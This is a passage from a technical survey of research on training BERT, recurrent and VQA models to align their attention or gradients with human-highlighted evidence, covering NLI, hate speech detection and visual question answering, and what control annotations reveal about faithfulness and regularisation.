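In natural language inference, a model predicts whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. With the standard training data, models can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, tried to reduce this reliance on the hypothesis by training BERT's attention on e-SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs with highlighted words and written explanations.

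For the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed", the explanation includes "dog", "sleeping" and "swims", so these words become the target. The alignment loss was the squared difference between the target and the attention from BERT's classification position. Stacey and colleagues applied this loss with λ = 1 to only the three of the last layer's 12 attention heads that benefited most. They averaged accuracy over 25 training runs.

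| Test data | Ordinary BERT | Trained attention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, same source as the training data | 89.77 | 90.17 | +0.40 |
| SNLI-hard, pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong | 79.36 | 80.15 | +0.79 |
| MNLI, matched | 72.28 | 73.19 | +0.91 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 72.52 | 73.36 | +0.84 |
| HANS, pairs on which simple word-matching rules fail | 56.83 | 58.42 | +1.59 |
| ANLI, pairs written to fool models | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.40 |

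The gains on SNLI and MNLI are small but statistically significant. The gain on HANS is not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Accuracy on SNLI rose by only 0.1 points with DeBERTa, a stronger model.

Unlike Zhong and colleagues, Stacey and colleagues used a control annotation, training BERT on target attention shuffled among the words of each sentence. Accuracy fell below that of ordinary BERT, to 89.50% on SNLI and 78.84% on SNLI-hard, so the gains depended on which words people had chosen.

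The control also casts doubt on one of their explanations. Training all 12 heads raised the share of attention on the premise and the following separator from 23% to 51%, and they suggest that this shift may explain the better results on SNLI-hard. But shuffling the annotations within each sentence leaves the premise's share of the target unchanged, so if more attention to the premise were enough, the shuffled annotations should have helped too.

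The overlap score rose far more than accuracy. Token F1 rose from almost zero to 56.9% for the premise and from 49.8% to 69.1% for the hypothesis. Stacey and colleagues examined where the attention went but did not remove any words to see whether the predictions depended on them. The gain on SNLI-hard is indirect evidence that BERT relied a little less on the hypothesis-only shortcut, but it doesn't show that BERT relied more on the annotated words.

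### Gains on unfamiliar data

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) studied OOD performance more broadly. They trained models on short film reviews or e-SNLI with many combinations of saliency method and alignment loss, then evaluated them on other datasets, on examples with small changes of meaning, and on artificial sentences that test specific language skills.

None of the combinations significantly improved performance on new examples from the training dataset, but many did on other datasets. With one attention loss, accuracy rose from 92.1% to 94.8% on Yelp reviews and from 89.8% to 96.2% on long film reviews. A list of sentiment words often worked about as well as annotations of individual reviews. Much of the benefit therefore did not require people to mark the evidence in each review.

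The examples with small changes of meaning come closest to a test of reliance. Someone edits a text so that the correct label changes, and the model gets credit only if it labels the original and all its edited versions correctly. For film reviews, this consistency score rose from 73.9% to 81.3% with the same attention loss. For inference, one gradient loss raised accuracy by about nine points on both the original and the edited pairs, but consistency fell from 16.8% to 16.2%, so the model got more answers right without getting better at following the changes in the evidence.

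Later work found less consistent gains. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained the attention of four language models on six datasets. BERT benefited on unfamiliar topics, but the results varied by task and model. Even when the annotated words alone were enough for a model to predict the label, training on them did not reliably bring larger gains.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, asked whether such gains come from greater reliance on the annotated words. They used the same kind of model and the same short film reviews as Joshi and colleagues, but with 15 training runs instead of three. The gain from training attention on long film reviews was about two points of F1, much of it because fewer runs generalised badly.

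They also examined the trained models with saliency methods that the loss had not targeted. Their overlap score, AUC, is the probability that an annotated word ranks above an unannotated one, so chance is 50%.

| Measure | No alignment loss | Loss on last-layer attention | Strict limit on rollout loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| AUC, attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
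| AUC, input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| AUC, ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| AUC, DecompX | 58.5 | 58.4 | 76.9 |
| F1, short film reviews | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| F1, Yelp reviews (OOD) | 94.4 | 95.1 | 92.4 |

Applying the usual loss to last-layer attention more than doubled that attention's AUC but hardly changed the AUC of the other methods, apart from a modest rise for ALTI. Ferreira and colleagues call this "hacking" the loss. They believe the model kept relying on other words in its lower layers, which last-layer attention does not show.

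Rollout combines the attention of all layers, which makes it harder to game. Adding rollout to the loss in the usual way changed little, because the alignment loss stayed high during training. When Ferreira and colleagues forced that loss to stay low, the scores from every saliency method shifted towards the annotated words, but performance fell on both familiar and unfamiliar reviews. Greater reliance on annotated words therefore does not seem to explain the improvement in OOD performance.

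### Random words and planted punctuation

The extra loss may improve performance for reasons other than reliance on the annotated words. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained BERT and DeBERTa to attend to randomly selected words, avoiding the annotated ones where possible. Performance often improved about as much as with human annotations. They suggest that the extra loss acts as noise and prevents overfitting. When they shuffled the labels so that models could learn only by memorising, models trained without the extra loss soon began to overfit, but those trained with human or random annotations did not.

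This seems to contradict Stacey and colleagues' shuffled control, which lowered accuracy. The amount of data may explain the difference. Herrewijnen and colleagues saw the largest gains with 100 or 200 training examples, while Stacey and colleagues had about 550,000 and so less overfitting to prevent. Zhong and colleagues also used small corpora, so noise could explain part of their gain, although an LSTM may behave differently from BERT.

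Human annotations did have an advantage when the training data contained a strong shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and, in a share of them, changed the punctuation so that positive reviews had exclamation marks and negative ones had question marks. They then tested BERT on unmodified reviews and on reviews with the punctuation reversed. These are the F1 scores with a squared-error alignment loss:

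| Training reviews with the shortcut | Test reviews | No alignment loss | Random words | Human annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Unmodified | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 25% | Reversed | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 50% | Unmodified | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 50% | Reversed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | Unmodified | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 75% | Reversed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

With the shortcut in 75% of the training reviews, human annotations raised the score on unmodified reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, so BERT had learned much more from the words. But when the punctuation contradicted the words, it still almost always followed the punctuation. DeBERTa did better with an absolute-error loss, scoring 0.37 on these reversed reviews with human annotations, 0.20 with random words and 0.05 without an alignment loss. With human annotations, increasing λ also reduced the shortcut's influence.

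Herrewijnen and colleagues examined these models with SHAP, a perturbation method that averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words. The SHAP maps did not reflect the improvement. This also weakens Ferreira and colleagues' argument from unchanged saliency maps, because a model's reliance on words can change without the change appearing in such maps.

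## Hate speech classifiers trained on highlighted words

Online platforms use classifiers to find hate speech, and users and moderators may want to know why a classifier flagged a post. These classifiers are prone to treating the mere mention of a group, such as gay people or Muslims, as a sign of hostility. Researchers have trained them on the words that people highlighted as hateful, hoping to improve the explanations and reduce this bias.

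### The HateXplain dataset

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The paper used the majority label and set aside the 919 posts on which all three disagreed. Agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). For hateful and offensive posts, two or three workers also highlighted the words that justified the label. They highlighted about 5.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) per post, while the average post in the dataset had 23.4.

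Many of the highlights are slurs. Three words from the hate speech highlights occur in 30% of all hateful posts, and three from the offensive highlights occur in 47% of all offensive posts. A model could therefore reproduce much of the human annotation by learning a list of words, and a classifier trained only on labels probably uses many of the same words already.

Mathew and colleagues turned the highlights into a target for attention by averaging them across annotators and applying the softmax function, which makes the values add up to 1. Softmax alone gives a rather flat target. If everyone highlights the same 5 tokens in a 23-token post, those tokens together get only 43% of the attention. Dividing the values by a small number, the temperature, before applying softmax sharpens the target, and a temperature of 0.2 would raise the share to 98%. For normal posts, the target is equal attention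 on every token.

Mathew and colleagues trained a recurrent network and BERT on these targets. In BERT, the loss acted on the last layer's attention from the classification position. They set λ to 100 because this gave the best classification performance, not the best overlap. The table shows each score first without the alignment loss, then with it. The removal tests used the five tokens with the highest saliency.

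| Model and saliency method | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, attention | 0.369 → 0.506 | 0.643 → 0.841 | 0.278 → 0.281 | 0.001 → 0.039 |
| Recurrent network, LIME | 0.386 → 0.407 | 0.650 → 0.685 | 0.308 → 0.343 | −0.075 → −0.075 |
| BERT, attention | 0.497 → 0.411 | 0.778 → 0.626 | 0.447 → 0.424 | 0.057 → 0.160 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.468 → 0.452 | 0.747 → 0.722 | 0.436 → 0.500 | 0.008 → 0.004 |

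In the recurrent network, token F1 rose by almost 14 points for attention but by only 2 for LIME, which the loss did not target. Removing the words with the most attention lowered the network's confidence about as much as before.

BERT's attention got worse on all four measures, although the loss trained that attention directly. Mathew and colleagues found that increasing λ generally improved overlap, but they do not explain BERT's decline. The equal-attention target for normal posts may have made the task harder, but the recurrent network had the same targets and still improved.

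BERT's classifications did benefit slightly. Accuracy rose from 0.690 to 0.698, and subgroup AUC, a measure of bias on which higher is better, rose from 0.762 to 0.807. For one community, subgroup AUC is the probability that the model gives a toxic post mentioning that community a higher toxicity score than a normal post mentioning it. The overall figure combines ten communities and gives most weight to the worst results. Training on highlights may therefore have made BERT less biased without making its attention more plausible. But without a control annotation, it's also possible that the extra loss helped simply by preventing overfitting, as Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest for sentiment models.

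### Supervised Rational Attention

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher overlap on the same dataset. Its method, Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), trains a single attention head in BERT-base to match the highlights. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and the supervised head is in the ninth layer (head 7 in layer 8, counting from 0). The other 143 heads, 36 of them in later layers, are not supervised this way.

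The alignment loss is

(1/n) Σ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

where n is the number of tokens and aᵢ is the head's attention from the classification position to token i, scaled to add up to 1. The target rᵢ is 1 if at least half of the annotators who gave highlights chose the token, and 0 otherwise. The loss applies only to hateful and offensive posts with highlights, and its weight λ is 10.

With more than one highlighted token, this loss can't reach zero, because the attention adds up to 1 while the targets add up to k, the number of highlighted tokens. Multiplying out the square gives

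n × loss = k − 2m + Σaᵢ²

where m is the share of attention on highlighted tokens. Training can lower the loss by raising m or by spreading attention more evenly. In a post with 23 tokens, 5 of them highlighted, equal attention on every token gives a loss of 0.200. Putting all attention on one highlighted token gives 0.174, and spreading it evenly over all five gives the minimum, 0.139. Multiplied by 10, the difference between equal attention and the minimum is about 0.61. For comparison, going from an even guess among three labels to complete certainty lowers the task loss by 1.10. A weight of 10 is therefore less extreme than it sounds.

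The table compares SRA with two versions of ordinary BERT. Eilertsen and colleagues took the first from the HateXplain paper and trained the second themselves, with λ set to 0. They report no AUPRC or removal tests for the second.

| Measure | Plain BERT (HateXplain paper) | Own BERT, λ = 0 | SRA, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU F1 | 0.130 | 0.019 | 0.539 |
| Token F1 | 0.497 | 0.122 | 0.651 |
| AUPRC | 0.778 | – | 0.753 |
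| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.447 | – | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | – | −0.013 |
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.684 | 0.696 |
| Subgroup AUC | 0.762 | 0.717 | 0.714 |

IoU F1 rises far more than token F1 partly because it uses a threshold. A post counts as a match only if its IoU exceeds 0.5, which is equivalent to a token F1 above 0.667. A post whose token F1 rises from 0.65 to 0.68 therefore goes from a miss to a full match. The paper's headline claim of 2.4 times better explainability compares SRA's IoU F1 with the 0.222 scored by Mathew and colleagues' recurrent network.

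AUPRC fell, so the improvement was not uniform. People had also marked 93.7% of the tokens SRA highlighted, but it highlighted only 57.9% of all the tokens people marked. Its attention seems to pick out a few obvious words and rank the rest less well.

Eilertsen and colleagues describe the lower subgroup AUC as a drawback of training on highlights, but their own BERT scored 0.717 without any alignment loss. This suggests that nearly all of the fall from the earlier paper's 0.762 reflects some difference between the two papers' set-ups. Set-up differences also seem to explain much of their improvement in a related measure, on which low scores mean that the model misses toxic posts about a community. On that measure, plain BERT scored 0.757 in the earlier paper, their own BERT 0.817 and SRA 0.835.

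### The claim of greater faithfulness

The paper's abstract describes SRA's explanations as "more faithful and human-aligned". The claim of human alignment has good support, but the two removal tests gave conflicting results on faithfulness. Sufficiency improved by 0.070, and its negative value means the model was slightly more confident when it saw only the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness fell by 0.030, so removing those words reduced confidence less than removing the words plain BERT attended to. Among the BERT models in the comparison, including those explained with LIME, SRA had the best sufficiency and the worst comprehensiveness.

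Together, the two results could mean that the highlighted words are enough to produce the prediction, but that other words in the post would also produce it. Eilertsen and colleagues infer from comprehensiveness that the model uses the wider context as well as the highlighted words. A low sufficiency score may also mean only that a few slurs are easy to classify on their own.

The comparison is uncertain in both directions. SRA's scores are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations of 0.019 for comprehensiveness and 0.012 for sufficiency, while the baseline is a single published figure. Two versions of ordinary BERT also differed by 0.045 in subgroup AUC, so a difference of 0.030 between papers is hard to interpret.

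The number of removed words may differ too. Judging by its precision and recall, SRA highlighted roughly three tokens for every five that people marked, whereas Mathew and colleagues always used the top five. Removing fewer words usually lowers confidence less, which would worsen SRA's comprehensiveness score. Keeping fewer words would also worsen its sufficiency score, which would make its good result there more impressive.

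Both tests also depend on each model's initial confidence. Suppose one model's confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.50 when the highlighted words are removed, and another's falls from 0.85 to 0.43. The first has the higher comprehensiveness, 0.45 against 0.42, although the second lost a slightly larger share of its confidence. Eilertsen and colleagues give an example with a larger gap in initial confidence. For a post labelled hate speech that compares admitting refugees to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop, their ordinary BERT gave "offensive" a probability of 90%, and SRA gave it 60%. Comprehensiveness on this post could therefore be at most 0.90 for BERT and 0.60 for SRA.

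The SRA paper presents the same post as evidence that SRA attends to the dehumanising metaphor. The supervised head gave weight to words people had highlighted, and the probability of hate speech rose from 7% to 39%, but the predicted label was still wrong.

Their experiment in Portuguese gave similarly mixed results. They trained BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT, on HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Instagram comments, and compared it with published results for ordinary BERTimbau explained with LIME. SRA had a higher token F1 (0.745 against 0.670) and better sufficiency (−0.036 against 0.024), but its comprehensiveness was only half as high (0.454 against 0.909). LIME has a natural advantage in removal tests because it is a perturbation method. Even so, its highlights were much better than the supervised attention at identifying the words that a model's predictions depended on.

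Another method in the English comparison shows that a model can have high comprehensiveness without high overlap. Kim, Lee and Sohn introduced Masked Rationale Prediction (MRP) in 2022. It first trains BERT to fill in hidden parts of the human highlights, then trains it on the labels. MRP's IoU F1 was only 0.141, but it scored higher than SRA on comprehensiveness (0.479), accuracy (0.704) and subgroup AUC (0.815).

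### One head among 144

Eilertsen and colleagues varied the weight of the alignment loss from 0 to 100. These are the results for a selection of weights:

| λ | IoU F1 | Token F1 | Classification F1 | Subgroup AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.019 | 0.122 | 0.671 | 0.717 |
| 0.05 | 0.397 | 0.540 | 0.670 | 0.714 |
| 10 | 0.537 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.712 |
| 100 | 0.572 | 0.678 | 0.694 | 0.716 |

A weight of only 0.05 produced three quarters of the total rise in token F1, while classification F1 stayed the same. Across all eleven weights tested, classification F1 ranged from 0.669 to 0.694 without a clear trend. At a weight of 10, the standard deviation of classification F1 between training runs was 0.010.

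In the run without an alignment loss, only 26.5% of the tokens this head highlighted were in the human annotation. That is close to what random choice would give, since people mark a little under a quarter of the tokens in an average post. Yet the model classified posts almost as well as SRA did. In Portuguese, the corresponding head had a token F1 of zero, and in one example it put 63% of its attention on the classification position, which is not a word in the post. The classifier still reached an F1 of 0.903. These models could therefore classify posts well without this head attending to the words people highlighted.

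The choice of head made little difference. When Eilertsen and colleagues supervised each of the 12 heads in layer 8 in turn, IoU F1 ranged from 0.528 to 0.551 and classification F1 from 0.665 to 0.685. When they supervised the average attention of all heads in a single layer, for each layer from 6 to 11, IoU F1 ranged from 0.523 to 0.541. Classification F1 was 0.684 for layer 6 and 0.683 for layer 11, which suggests that the decision doesn't depend mainly on the supervised attention. If it did, the choice of layer would probably matter, because five more layers can gather information from anywhere in the post after layer 6, while the output of layer 11 goes directly to the classifier.

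Eilertsen and colleagues interpret these results as robustness, which is right if the only goal is for attention to match the highlights. The results are less reassuring about faithfulness, because they suggest that almost any head can learn to reproduce human highlights as a side task while the rest of the network still makes the decision.

This does not prove that the decision stayed the same, because the alignment loss also adjusts the layers below the supervised head, which could change what the model relies on without changing its accuracy. It also doesn't show that the model ignores the highlighted words. The model may well use slurs through other heads, in which case the supervised head would attend to the right words without being how the model uses them.

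In one of the paper's examples, SRA correctly classified a friendly post containing a reclaimed racial slur as non-offensive. The supervised head put 99% of its attention on the two pieces of the slur. Eilertsen and colleagues take such patterns as a sign that supervision may help models distinguish friendly from hostile uses. But the slur alone doesn't show that the post is friendly, so the model must have used the surrounding words, which received almost none of that head's attention.

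The run with λ = 0 is a fair control for the effect of the alignment loss on overlap, accuracy and bias, because everything else stays the same. But that run has no removal tests, so there is no like-for-like comparison of faithfulness. The paper also has no control annotation, so the small differences in accuracy can't be attributed to the words people marked.

Two simple tests would help settle where the model makes its decision. The first is to make the supervised head pay equal attention to every word and count how many predictions change. If few do, the head contributes little to the decision. The second is to delete the words people highlighted from the inputs to both SRA and the λ = 0 model and compare how much each model's confidence falls.

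### Reimplementations and follow-ups in 2026

*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reimplemented SRA and MRP with several ways of combining the annotators' highlights. Its scores for standard SRA on overlap and ordinary removal tests are identical to the original ones, so they are not an independent check. The paper also added "soft" removal tests, which scale down each token's numerical representation according to its attention instead of deleting the token.

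| English data | SRA | MRP |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.417 | 0.479 |
| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.442 | 0.652 |
| Sufficiency | −0.013 | 0.067 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.283 | 0.145 |

SRA's advantage in sufficiency disappears in the soft version, so even its better removal result depends on how the test is done. This does not mean that MRP's attention is more faithful overall, because the soft tests are sensitive to how concentrated attention is, and SRA's is very concentrated.

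In one variant, Muscato and colleagues trained SRA on "random" highlights. Its IoU F1 was 0.557, slightly above the original, while accuracy fell from 0.696 to 0.659. They do not say which tokens they sampled from. A model trained on tokens from anywhere in a post should not match human highlights this well, so the sample probably came from words that annotators had chosen, in which case this variant is not the missing control. They also used a single random seed, which makes small differences unreliable.

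The highlights of different annotators in HateXplain had an average IoU of only 0.35. SRA's token F1 of 0.651 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.48, so the model matches the majority highlights better than people match each other. A majority vote removes individual differences, which makes it easier to predict than any one person's choices. A high score therefore reflects agreement with a composite that may not correspond to anyone's actual reasons.

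Muscato and colleagues acknowledge that attention may not capture a model's reasoning and plan to test gradient and perturbation methods. The model card for the released classifier, *SRA-BERT for Hate Speech Detection*, presents the attention weights as actually explaining the model's decisions, but later describes them as "not guaranteed causal explanations". Its sample code also averages attention from every position in the post, while the paper's loss applies only to attention from the classification position. Users who follow the code may therefore see a different attention map from the one the paper describes.

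Other recent work changes the annotations or adds training goals. In *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, Vargas, Trager and colleagues align attention with passages that experts marked as morally significant, because they consider existing models too dependent on surface wording. These annotations may be less like a list of slurs, which would make them harder to match, but an attention head can still match them without controlling the model's decision.

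*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) combines training on highlights with a second objective that removes demographic information from the model's internal representation. It reports that improving the classifier does not by itself make explanations equally good for different groups, and that training has to target this directly. It also says that the highlights make the encoder attend to evidence humans identified, and links this to better generalisation and higher plausibility. The SRA ablations are a reason to be cautious about that explanation, because plausibility rose greatly in them with almost no change in how well the model classified posts.

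## Visual question answering models trained on the wrong regions

In visual question answering (VQA), a model gives a short answer to a question about a photograph. In 2019, two methods trained models to rely on the image regions that people considered relevant, and accuracy on a difficult test rose by 7 to 10 points. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) reported similar gains from training on the regions that people had considered irrelevant.

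### A test with changed answer frequencies

Many questions have a likely answer that a model can learn without using the image. Bananas are usually yellow, and about 40% of questions that begin with "what sport" have the answer "tennis". Researchers call this shortcut a language prior. Ordinary test data does not expose it because its answers have the same frequencies as those in the training data.

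VQA-CP ("changing priors") rearranges the VQAv2 dataset so that the answer frequencies for each type of question differ between training and test. The most common answer to "what sport" might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test. "No" is more common than "yes" in training and less common in the test. A model that has memorised the training frequencies should therefore fail, so researchers came to treat accuracy on VQA-CP as a sign of visual grounding (basing the answer on the relevant part of the image).

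But a model can also improve on this test by no longer favoring answers that were common in training. Suppose "no" is the right answer to 70% of yes/no questions in training and 30% in the test. A model that always answers "no" scores 30% in the test, while one that guesses at random scores 50%, 20 points more, without using the image.

### HINT: matching a human ranking

Both methods start from UpDn (Bottom-Up Top-Down), a standard model at the time. An object detector proposes regions of the image, typically 36, and describes each with a list of numbers called a feature vector. A recurrent network encodes the question, an attention layer weights the regions, and a few more layers combine the weighted features with the encoded question to choose an answer.

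Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, introduced Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT). As human annotations, they used the mouse maps from Das and colleagues' experiment, which cover only about 6% of the data. Each region gets a human score of E_in/(E_in + E_out), where E_in and E_out are the average values of the human map inside and outside the region. The model's own score for a region, α, is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's feature vector. The total loss is

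Σ |α_r′ − α_r| + λ × task loss

The sum covers every pair of regions, r and r′, that the model and people rank in opposite orders. Here λ weights the task loss instead of the alignment loss, and Selvaraju and colleagues set it to 10.

For example, suppose people score three regions 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the model's scores are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. The model ranks the first region below the other two, so the sum is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Dividing all the gradients by ten would lower the sum to 0.05 without correcting the ranking, so this loss has the same weakness as other penalties on raw gradients.

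HINT raised UpDn's accuracy from 39.49% to 46.73% on VQA-CP and from 62.85% to 63.38% on VQAv2. Applying the same ranking loss to the attention weights instead of the gradients left accuracy on VQA-CP at 39.37%. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that the layers after the attention can still ignore the image. When they masked regions one at a time, the changes in the answer's score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients and only 0.10 with attention. They concluded that HINT ensures that the network uses the regions people specified.

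The attention loss may also have failed because it cannot directly change the layers after the attention, where the model combines the image with the question. If the gain came from disrupting the language priors in those layers, a gradient loss could produce it but an attention loss could not.

### SCR: separating influential regions from the rest

Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that the image region that supports the correct answer often supports a wrong answer even more strongly. When the UpDn model was asked what a man was eating, it answered "hot dog", and the region that most influenced this answer contained the banana he was eating.

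Their method, self-critical reasoning (SCR), does not need a full ranking. It divides the regions into a set I of six that are probably influential and the remaining regions. If S(a, i) is the sensitivity of answer a to region i, computed from gradients, and a* is the correct answer, the first loss is

min over i in I of Σ max(S(a*, j) − S(a*, i), 0), summed over all j outside I

This loss is zero as soon as one region in the set affects the correct answer at least as much as every region outside it. The second loss takes the region in I with the lowest sum, v*, and up to five wrong answers that the model prefers to the correct one:

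Σ w(a) × (S(a, v*) − S(a*, v*))

It lowers the influence of v* on the wrong answers relative to its influence on the correct one. The weight w(a) is small when a wrong answer is close in meaning to the correct one, such as "cattle" for "cow".

SCR raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.7% to 49.5% with regions derived from people's written explanations, and to 49.2% with the mouse maps. It reached 48.5% with regions that a program chose by matching nouns in the question and answer to detected objects. These automatic sets contained only 54% to 57% of the objects in the human-derived sets, so most of the gain did not depend on human annotations. With written explanations, accuracy rose mainly on yes/no questions, from 42.7% to 72.4%. It rose from 46.1% to 48.0% on miscellaneous questions and fell from 11.9% to 10.9% on questions about numbers.

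### Inverted and random regions

Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned a trained UpDn model with HINT or SCR, using only the examples that had human annotations, and then repeated the training with three control annotations. For the inverted annotations, they subtracted each human score from 1, so the least relevant regions became the most important. For the fixed random annotations, they drew each score between 0 and 1 once. For the redrawn annotations, they drew new random scores at every pass through the training data. These are the average accuracies on VQA-CPv2 over five runs:

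| Annotations | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Fixed random | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Redrawn random | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

Within each method, the test scores differ by at most 0.2 points. The success of the redrawn annotations is especially informative because they give the model no consistent region to learn.

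Shrestha and colleagues averaged accuracy over 5,000 subsets of the test questions and compared the versions with Welch's t-test. Every version differed significantly from UpDn, but no two versions of the same method differed significantly from each other (p was at least 0.3). Welch's test treats the two sets of results as independent, but both models answered the same questions, so a paired test might have been more sensitive. Even if a paired test had found a 0.2-point difference significant, that difference would explain almost none of a gain of 8 or 9 points.

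Shrestha and colleagues also measured prediction overlap, the share of questions that two models both answer correctly or both answer wrongly. HINT trained on human regions overlapped with its control versions on 89.7% to 91.9% of questions and with UpDn on 83.6%. For SCR, the figures were 89.3% to 92.0% and 85.6%. They take the high overlap between versions as a sign that the versions work in similar ways.

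The overlap was incomplete, though. HINT's control versions agreed with one another more closely, on 93.9% to 96.9% of questions. Training on the human regions therefore probably changed some answers, but it corrected about as many as it made wrong.

Accuracy on the training data fell by 8 to 14 points in all versions. A model that had learned to find the evidence in the image should do well on both the training and test sets, since the training images contain it too. Shrestha and colleagues instead attribute the test gains to regularisation, meaning that the extra loss stops the model from fitting the training data, including its language priors, too closely.

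### A penalty that needs no annotations

If this is correct, a loss that has nothing to do with image regions should work too. Shrestha and colleagues tried

total loss = BCE(P, A) + λ × BCE(P, 0)

where P is the model's list of probabilities for all possible answers and A is the list of correct scores. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, penalises each probability for differing from its target. The second term sets every target to zero, so it penalises the model for giving any answer, right or wrong. For a correct answer with λ = 1, the two terms add up to −log p − log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5. The model can therefore no longer gain by becoming very confident.

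This penalty raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 to 48.9% when they applied it to a fixed 1% of the training examples, and to 48.2% when they applied it to all of them. Its gains came from the same kind of question as those of HINT and SCR:

| Training | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 41.1 | 12.0 | 47.2 |
| HINT, human regions | 65.2 | 13.8 | 47.5 |
| HINT, inverted regions | 67.2 | 13.5 | 47.1 |
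| HINT, fixed random regions | 66.9 | 13.8 | 46.9 |
| SCR, human regions | 70.3 | 11.5 | 48.0 |
| SCR, inverted regions | 73.4 | 11.5 | 46.4 |
| SCR, fixed random regions | 74.7 | 12.2 | 45.1 |
| Zero-answer penalty on 1% | 69.8 | 11.3 | 47.8 |

The pattern fits the change in answer frequencies. UpDn learned to prefer "no", which is the less common answer in the test set, so anything that weakens this preference helps. Number questions, which often require a model to find and count objects, hardly improved.

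On VQAv2 the priors are the same in training and test, so weakening a model's reliance on them lowers accuracy. The zero-answer penalty lowered UpDn's score from 64.4% to 62.6%, and HINT and SCR with human regions both lowered it to 61.3%. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small gain for HINT on VQAv2, but they applied the task loss to the whole training set during fine-tuning. Shrestha and colleagues also saw small gains with that set-up, but accuracy fell steadily when they fine-tuned only on annotated examples, as in the VQA-CP experiments.

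The exact mechanism is uncertain. If training fully minimised the penalised loss, the probability of every answer would fall by the same factor, 1 + λ, and the model's first choice would stay the same. At the start of fine-tuning, however, the penalty has the strongest effect on the answers with the highest probabilities, which are often the common ones. Shrestha and colleagues report results after eight passes through the data, so the change in first choices may depend on this early stage.

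In the same table, SCR scored 48.0% on the "other" questions with human regions and 45.1% with random ones. The overall scores don't show this difference because SCR did better on yes/no questions with random regions. The content of the annotations may therefore have mattered for some questions. But the zero-answer penalty scored 47.8% on the "other" questions without any regions, so random regions may have lowered the score rather than human regions raising it.

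### Whether grounding changed at all

The controls are strong evidence against the claim that the accuracy gain came from better grounding. In principle, human regions could have helped through grounding and random regions through regularisation, but it would be a coincidence if two separate mechanisms produced such similar gains on the same kinds of question. Whether the training changed grounding at all is a separate matter, and here human regions did make a difference for HINT. The table gives the rank correlation between the model's gradients and the human scores on VQA-CPv2:

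| Annotations | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Human | 0.102 | 0.034 |
| Inverted | −0.005 | 0.058 |
| Fixed random | 0.051 | −0.025 |
| Redrawn random | 0.057 | −0.038 |

HINT matched the human scores best when it trained on them, although training on random scores produced nearly half of the increase. SCR matched the human scores better after training on inverted regions than after training on human ones, which Shrestha and colleagues call surprising. All of these correlations are close to zero.

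Shrestha and colleagues also measured the share of correct answers that were properly grounded, meaning that the region the answer was most sensitive to was among the three most relevant regions in the human annotation. Both methods scored higher with human regions than with control annotations. Even with human regions, only 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's were properly grounded.

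These shares are low but not negligible. In an image with 36 regions, a random one would be among the top three about 8% of the time. The detector's regions also often overlap, so a model may use the right object through a region that ranks fourth. But the measure uses gradients, which the alignment losses trained directly. Removing the relevant regions and comparing the effect across the versions would test reliance better.

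### The argument from inaccurate image features

Reich and Schultz (2024) argue in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that such experiments give the methods little chance to work. If a region covers a cow but the detector describes it as something else, training the model to rely on that region teaches it to use wrong information. In their data from GQA, a dataset whose questions come from detailed descriptions of each scene, the detector supplied all the relevant information for only 30% of the training questions. Matching regions to annotations by position marked an average of 5.4 regions per question as relevant, but only 2.6 had the right content.

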